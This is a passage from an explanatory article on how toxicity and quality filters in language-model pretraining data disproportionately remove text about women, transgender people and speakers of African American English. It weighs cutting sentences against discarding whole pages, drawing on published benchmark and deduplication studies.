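| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma-type classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
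| Quality, based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Most harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, although with Perspective the difference was tiny or absent. C4's list removed mentions of Western women at 1.8 times the rate for Western men, and the Dolma-type classifier did so at three times the rate. But the classifier removed so little that its gap was only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the list. Both the ratio and the percentage-point gap matter to a developer who wants to limit the damage.

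The occupations of the people mentioned explain part of the difference. Among Western women, the harm filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, although this is not one of the group's five most common occupations. For men, the occupations in the removed text resembled those in the original text. The list's most frequent match was "dick", which is also short for Richard, so it probably removed mentions of some men because of their names.

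The quality filters removed far more mentions of every group, and affected men more than women. They are poor substitutes for harm filters, since the one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those that a harm filter flagged. The comparison includes only people the researchers could find in their database, so it covers public figures, not ordinary people or groups as a whole.

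### An audit of single sentences

Much of the damage in C4 comes from discarding a long page for one word, which filtering by sentence might avoid. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested filters on single sentences in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). They searched about 103,000 pages from the same 2024 crawl for mentions of gender and regional origin, then ran four pretraining filters on the sentences: C4's word list, Dolma's classifier, Hatebase, and HateBERT (a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities). They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input and output while people use it.

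| Sentences that mention | C4's list | Dolma | Hatebase | HateBERT | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% | 0.1% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
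| Western Europe | 46.4% | 29.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

According to the paper, these percentages come from a pool of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that C4's list flags half of everything written about cisgender people. In such a pool, a high rate for one filter can mean that it flags a group more often, or that the other filters flag the group less often. The paper's description of the pool also can't be quite right, because the four rates in each row would then add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%. The figures are better evidence of differences between groups than of how much text any filter would remove.

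C4's list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The team did not use the guardrails to select the pool, so the selection is less likely to be the only cause of the difference. The difference may partly reflect the web itself, since C4's list consists largely of sexual vocabulary and pornographic sites use "trans" as a category. The rates of nearly 100% for Central America might likewise come from many similar adult adverts.

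Dolma's classifier, by contrast, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and women only slightly more often than men. It flagged few sentences about Central America, but 45.2% of those about Southern Asia. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often because the slurs it lists target other groups. All these filters judged the same sentences, so the differences between them come from how they score text, not from the unit they judge. Running a scorer that is biased against a group on sentences instead of pages does not remove the bias.

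Stranisci and colleagues then asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman, whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. One flagged sentence described characters in a work of fiction, including an African American drag queen. Dolma's classifier flagged another sentence that explained how doctors examine a wart.

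The figure of 88.5% is not a general error rate for filters. The team deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are probably harder than average. They also asked the students to weigh the cost of keeping a sentence against the cost of removing it, not to judge whether it was toxic. The two gave the same answer 85% of the time. Because they usually chose to keep a sentence, they would often have agreed by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46. (Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.)

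Their reasons show how much these decisions depend on who is judging. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as a commodity, but wanted to keep 22 others so that sex workers would remain visible. One of the political views they wanted to keep was a claim that the Democratic Party was bringing in foreigners to gain votes. A specialist looking for extremist narratives might well have removed it. All three guardrails had flagged that sentence, but none of the filters had.

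### What a smaller unit changes

Filtering smaller units does not remove a filter's bias, but it greatly changes how much text the bias removes. Suppose two groups write pages of 50 harmless sentences, and the second group writes 1% of all pages. A classifier wrongly flags 1% of the first group's sentences and 3% of the second group's. The earlier any-hit formula, again treating errors as independent, gives the following losses.

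| Rule | First group loses | Second group loses | Ratio | Gap | Second group's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut flagged sentences | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 0.98% |
| Discard page after any hit | 39.5% | 78.2% | 2 | 38.7 points | 0.36% |
| Discard page if over 10% flagged | 0.001% | 0.37% | About 340 | 0.4 points | 1.00% |

Discarding pages under the any-hit rule instead of cutting sentences lowers the ratio between the groups from 3 to 2 but makes the gap between them much larger. The any-hit rule removes nearly two thirds of the second group's share of the corpus, while cutting sentences barely changes that share, so the ratio alone would misleadingly suggest that the any-hit rule treats the groups more equally. The share rule has by far the largest ratio but does almost no damage, because it discards hardly any clean pages from either group.

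The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much text C4 could have kept by deleting sentences instead of whole pages. If every page had 50 sentences and listed words occurred independently, removal rates of 42% and 6.2% would mean that about 1.1% of sentences in African American English and 0.13% of those in White-aligned English contained a listed word. Deleting only those sentences would still have removed African American English at more than eight times the rate of White-aligned English, but it would have removed about 1% of the African American English text instead of 42%. Lyrics repeat such words, and real pages vary in length, so the true loss would probably have been higher.

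Small units also give a classifier less evidence. Blodgett and O'Connor tested four language detectors on 20,000 tweets, half with typically African American vocabulary and half with typically White vocabulary. Nearly all the tweets were in English. For tweets of up to five words, Twitter's detector classified 73.7% of the White-aligned tweets as English but only 54.0% of the African American-aligned ones. IBM's detector had a gap of 15.1 percentage points on these short tweets and 1.6 points on tweets of more than 15 words. A third detector, langid.py, had its largest gap on tweets of six to ten words. It classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with over 99.9% confidence.

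Those detectors date from 2017 or earlier and identify languages, not abuse. But a toxicity classifier that scores one sentence at a time has a similar problem, because a single unfamiliar spelling or reclaimed slur makes up much of its evidence. The error rates of 1% and 3% could therefore both rise when a developer moves from filtering pages to filtering sentences, and the 3% rate could rise more.

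The arithmetic doesn't account for which 3% the filter cuts, and this matters because a biased filter tends to delete sentences that contain dialect or name a group. Suppose the trial report also quotes the victim, who speaks African American English and repeats the slur when describing the attack. An any-hit rule discards the whole page, so the model is trained on neither the account of the crime nor the victim's words. A sentence filter keeps the reporter's account in standard English but may delete everything the victim said. Cutting sentences can therefore preserve text about a group while removing text in its dialect.

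Filtering can also remove information about a text's subject. If a filter deletes the sentences that contain "gay" from an article about marriage law, a count of lost tokens would show almost no damage and the remaining text would still be fluent English, but it would no longer explain whose right to marry was in dispute.

Loss masking may be a better way to handle such passages, because the model can still use them as context. Some evidence also suggests that users want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote mainstream English to ones that wrote in their dialect. But masking would take the choice away from users who do want a reply in dialect.

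### What models lose

The first clear evidence that reducing toxicity can make models worse for minorities came from tests of methods that developers apply after pretraining. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four of these methods on a medium-sized version of GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. One method trained the model further on non-toxic comments, and the others changed or selected its output during generation. They measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in African American English, and on harmless tweets that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

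Detoxification made the model worse at predicting all three kinds of tweet, but not equally. With PPLM, the steering method described earlier, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on those that mention minorities. Another method, GeDi, steers the model with a second, smaller one, at a strength the developer chooses. Before any steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting in this comparison, it was almost 400 times as high.

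When the team gave the models the first half of a tweet to continue, human raters also found the continuations less relevant, less fluent and less consistent in style if the tweet was in African American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so both the dialect and the names of minority groups become associated with the label "toxic". A pretraining filter trained on such comments can learn the same associations, though the experiment did not test one.

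*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* provides more direct evidence, because its filter discarded pages from C4 before pretraining. The researchers measured both kinds of harm, using Wikipedia's metadata to find text about particular groups and separate samples to compare dialects. Reducing toxicity disproportionately increased the models' loss on text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. A model that is worse at predicting text about a group is also less likely to write about that group, even favourably.

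Newer research on queer slang suggests that a test for prejudice can miss this problem. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, containing more than 500 slang terms. Members of the communities checked a sample of the annotations. The team then measured how well 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on different data predicted the slang, and how strongly each model preferred prejudiced statements about queer people.

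Models with less measured prejudice tended to be worse at predicting the slang. One possible reason is that a corpus with little writing about queer people exposes a model to less prejudice but also to less of their language. The correlation does not prove this, since the corpora differed in many ways. Models trained on FineWeb text generally did worse with the slang than those trained on other Common Crawl text. FineWeb's quality rules or its list of adult sites may be the cause.

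The models also did worse on slang from African American and Latin American communities than on slang with no particular ethnic origin, and hate speech classifiers rated those terms as more toxic. A filter that uses such a classifier would therefore tend to remove more of the slang that models already handle less well.

Adding harmless text can undo some of the damage. When Veloso and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B on their collection, the model's measured prejudice fell for every queer community tested. The collection is tiny for pretraining data, but people had to check each sentence by hand. The public version contains only 3,405 of the nearly 6,000 candidates that had already passed a language model's screening.

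## What filtering does to knowledge and general ability

A filter can make a model worse for every user if it removes text that would have taught the model facts or reasoning. Discarding a whole page also discards any clean text on it. Cutting out only the unwanted passages keeps most of that text, but the sentences after a cut may no longer make sense.

Suppose a developer can use one classifier either to cut flagged sentences or to discard every page that contains one. Both methods affect the same pages and leave all others unchanged. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a model learns more from a page with missing sentences than from whatever would replace that page in training, such as a new page or a second pass over an old one.

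### Benchmark scores

To test Dolma's toxicity filter, Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and ran them on eight tests. Filtering improved scores on their main example, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday situation. Although the stricter threshold removes about a third of the text, it generally did better across the tests than the one Dolma adopted.

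The main text of the paper describes a filter that cut single sentences. If that is accurate, scores rose even though a third of the text was missing from within the pages. But the datasheet states at one point that the team removed documents containing toxic sentences, which would have left the remaining pages intact.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues compared filters by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens each. They replaced C4's punctuation rule, which cuts lines and removed around 30% of tokens, with a rule that discards whole pages. The table shows average scores on eight tests for that rule and two milder versions.

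| Pages discarded | Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 12% or fewer of lines end in punctuation | 10.14% | 42.85 |
| The same, but keeping pages with no such lines at all | 5.82% | 42.72 |
| Under 8% of lines, again keeping pages with none | 3.42% | 42.59 |

The 12% rule and FineWeb's two other page rules together raised the average by about 1% and beat C4's line rule, while removing fewer tokens. The combined rules also target other kinds of clutter, so this is not a clean comparison of line filtering with page filtering.

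The differences are also small. All 16 rules the team tried scored between 42.03 and 42.93. One rule, based on average line length, scored 42.12 when it removed all the pages it flagged and 42.93 when it removed only half of them, so several tenths of a point may be noise.

Another rule removed 56.71% of tokens, and the model trained on the filtered text still scored 42.58. This was possible because every model trained on 28 billion tokens, and far more than that remained after filtering. Gowtham and colleagues used the same design, training each model on only 10.6 billion tokens. Their least filtered version had 42.4 billion tokens, but the model trained on it scored 41.76, well below the model trained on the much smaller version with standard page rules. Such tests compare the value of an average token, so they can't show what happens when a developer runs short of text.

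An average score can also hide which knowledge a model has lost. FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb, yet training on it raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell by 20% for biology and 22% for mathematics, but it rose by 30% for sport and 40% for culture and the arts. Few common benchmarks would reveal the loss in sport or the arts. Toxicity filters can also reduce a model's knowledge. Longpre and colleagues found that question answering got slightly worse as they discarded more toxic pages.

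### Cutting poor lines

In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) ran the clearest test of cutting single lines. They had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 FineWeb pages as clean or as a type of poor text, using categories it generated itself. The model received up to 15 consecutive lines at a time. After the team merged similar labels, 14% of the 328,472 lines counted as poor. The largest groups were formatting problems and errors (4.0%), bibliographic references (2.7%), and advertising and spam (2.2%). On a sample of 726 lines, two people's judgments of which lines were clean mostly matched GPT-4o mini's labels, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.67.

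The team then used these labels to train DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, and scored each line in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. Removing lines that scored below 0.5 shrank the sample by 8%, and removing those below 0.9 shrank it by 25%. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times on each version for the same number of steps, so the runs with less data repeated some of it.

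Models trained on either cleaned version scored higher on HellaSwag, with an accuracy of about 0.31, and matched the original version's best score with 32% less training. The paper gives the improvement as 0.1 points, which can't be right on a scale from 0 to 1, because models trained on the original version would then have scored below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The real figure is probably closer to 0.01.

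The stricter version gives some evidence about the effect of holes in the text. It removed 25% of lines, although GPT-4o mini rated only 14% as poor. If the labelled pages are typical, more than two fifths of the removed lines were clean. Removing them did no visible harm, but HellaSwag uses short passages, so it might not show whether a model had become worse at following long texts.

The experiment does not show what happens when a filter cuts toxic lines. Only 0.74% of the labelled lines were offensive or inappropriate, and the classifier performed worst on this category. GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled even "shut up" as toxic. Most of the poor lines were clutter such as tags and copyright notices. Cutting these can rejoin the text around them, whereas cutting an abusive comment separates the replies from what they answer. Henriksson and colleagues also did not test removing random lines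 or discarding whole pages based on the same labels.

### When unfiltered text wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filtering when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce, a case the fixed-budget tests leave out. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five page-level filters to it. The loosest filter kept 50% of the tokens and the strictest kept 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often for many passes, and compared the lowest loss reached with each version on three cleaner collections, including C4 and FineWeb-Edu.

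For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered sample throughout. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than all five. It still did so when the team ran the strictest filter on about seven times as much text to compensate for how little it had kept.

A model trained on a small filtered sample sees the same pages again and again until they have little left to teach it, while the discarded pages still contain something useful. Using those pages takes a model large enough to learn from poor text without getting worse at good text. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that learns from several sources of text, each with its own pattern and each recognisable from its input. The lowest error the model can reach, beyond unavoidable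 noise, is

Σⱼ σⱼ², summed over j from r + 1 to ρ

where r is the model's capacity, ρ is the number of separate patterns, and σⱼ is the strength of the j-th strongest pattern. When r is at least ρ, the sum is zero and poor sources do no damage. When r is smaller, patterns from poor text compete with patterns from good text for limited capacity.

Whether unfiltered text beats filtered text depends heavily on scale. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the unfiltered 670-million-token sample before it did better than with RefinedWeb's filter, which keeps 13% of the text. It needed about three passes over 2 billion tokens and about ten over 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters never did better without the filter on the 10-billion-token sample. For a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, the team projects that unfiltered text would start to do better at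 about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs.

The poor text must also be recognisable and mostly free of false statements. A model of any size will learn the wrong capital if it often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France. To see how common such errors are, the team had GPT-5 mini check web pages against exam questions. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

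The filters in this study discard at least half of the text, whereas C4's blocklist removes about a fifth, so dropping a harm filter should bring a smaller benefit. The study also did not measure toxicity. A large model might learn hateful text without losing other abilities, but still produce it when prompted.

When computing power is the limit, quality filters do help, and Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined why. A common kind of filter trains a classifier to distinguish a trusted collection from ordinary web pages, then keeps the pages that score highest. Developers often assume that this selects text similar to the trusted collection. But an ideal classifier gives page x the score

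s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are the page's probability in the trusted collection and on the ordinary web. A page can therefore score well largely because it is unlike ordinary web text.

As Nait Saada and colleagues made such filters stricter, models with 350 million parameters generally did better on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. With most of the trusted collections, however, the models eventually became worse at predicting the collection itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The team also built a large trusted collection from the best-scoring 20% of web pages. A model trained directly on this collection reached 50.1% accuracy. When the team used the collection to train a new classifier, a model trained on the 1% of web pages that classifier scored highest reached 53.8%. They conclude that quality filters mainly help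 by removing bad text.

This fits with the success of unfiltered text at larger scale. Nait Saada and colleagues always kept enough pages to avoid repetition, so each poor page took the place of a better one. Mohri and colleagues repeated their text many times, so a poor page took the place of another repeat of a page the model had already seen. If filtering helps by removing bad text, removing only the bad lines should provide much of the same benefit while keeping the good lines around them. However, both teams filtered only whole pages.

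### Pages with holes

No published experiment seems to isolate the damage from holes left in pages, which would require training one model on intact pages and another on the same pages with random passages missing. The nearest substitutes come from deduplication, the removal of repeated text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compares several ways to treat a page that shares a passage with another page. Without deduplication, the average score over a set of tests was 43.51.

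| Treatment | Used alone | After removing near-duplicate pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the repeated passage | 45.84 | 46.28 |
| Cut the repeated passage | 47.24 | 47.11 |
| Discard the page if enough of it is repeated | 47.97 | 47.25 |
| Discard the page if any of it is repeated | 47.77 | 47.86 |

Discarding pages beat cutting passages by 0.1 to 0.8 points on the tests. Exact matching can start or end a cut in the middle of a sentence, so this is a demanding test of whether gaps in the text harm a model. Pages with copied passages may also be worse in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Cutting did slightly better than discarding every page with a repeat when the measure was how well the models predicted a varied collection of text. Masking came last on the tests, perhaps because masked text uses up part of the training budget without being a target. Masking abuse would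 use up training budget in the same way, but on far less text.

In a larger experiment, cutting repeated passages from the training text raised test scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 30-billion-parameter models at Tencent on versions of FineWeb-Edu, each for 295 billion tokens. With only near-duplicate pages removed, the average score on eight tests was 51.51. Three methods of also cutting repeated passages removed 7%, 10% and 21% of the remaining text and raised the average to 52.79, 52.90 and 52.14 respectively.

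Even the heaviest cutting helped, though less than the lighter versions. The extra gaps in the pages may have done some damage, or the method may have deleted useful repeated text such as quotations. The best of the three methods deletes only stretches of at least 100 characters to keep pages coherent, but the team did not test this rule separately. Cutting repeated passages is now common in open corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes removing duplicate pages and then repeated boilerplate within the remaining ones.

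Very heavy cutting lowered scores. Penedo and colleagues tried three ways of deleting lines that recur anywhere in FineWeb, and all three lowered scores while removing between 77.8% and 85% of tokens. Deleting lines leaves gaps within pages, but these were not the only problem. Keeping only one page per web address leaves no such gaps, and it also lowered scores, removing 71.5% of tokens.

Mohri and colleagues tested a more extreme kind of broken context by adding pages with their words in random order. This made small models worse. A model with 330 million parameters, trained for enough passes over the data, made better predictions with every addition except the largest, which the team expected to help eventually too. The benefit disappeared for the first token of a page, where no earlier words show whether the page is shuffled. Broken text seems mainly to waste training rather than do lasting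 damage, provided a model can detect it. Breaks are harder to detect when removing text joins two unrelated sentences smoothly, and Yuan and colleagues found that plausible wrong words did more damage as context than random ones.

### Lost pages against broken context

A developer filtering a large general corpus can easily make up for the clean pages lost. C4's blocklist removes 21% of tokens, so a developer with no other text could match the original token count by training on the remaining text about 1.3 times. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research in which repetition lost much of its value only after about four passes.

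Rare topics are different because few pages cover them. If a filter discards 90% of the pages on the history of racist propaganda, the developer would have to train on the remaining pages ten times to supply the same number of tokens, and the facts found only on the discarded pages would still be missing. The developer would also have to notice the shortage, which an average benchmark score is unlikely to reveal. For such a topic, removing spans from a page is probably much better than discarding the whole page. Removing only spans can also protect neighbouring subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that token filtering preserved more capability in biology than page filtering did for the same loss of capability in medicine.

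Gaps in the text become a bigger problem as a filter cuts more sentences. If it cuts them at random, the chance that a remaining sentence still has all ten sentences before it is 90% when the filter cuts 1% of sentences, 54% when it cuts 6%, and under 2% when it cuts a third. Real cuts tend to cluster, which leaves longer stretches intact but can also remove a whole argument and leave only the reply to it.

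The position of a cut matters too, because a model predicts each token only from the text before it. In the trial report, the two abusive comments come after the article, so cutting them can affect only the model's predictions of later comments. Cutting the sentence that quotes the defendant affects its predictions of the rest of the report and every comment.
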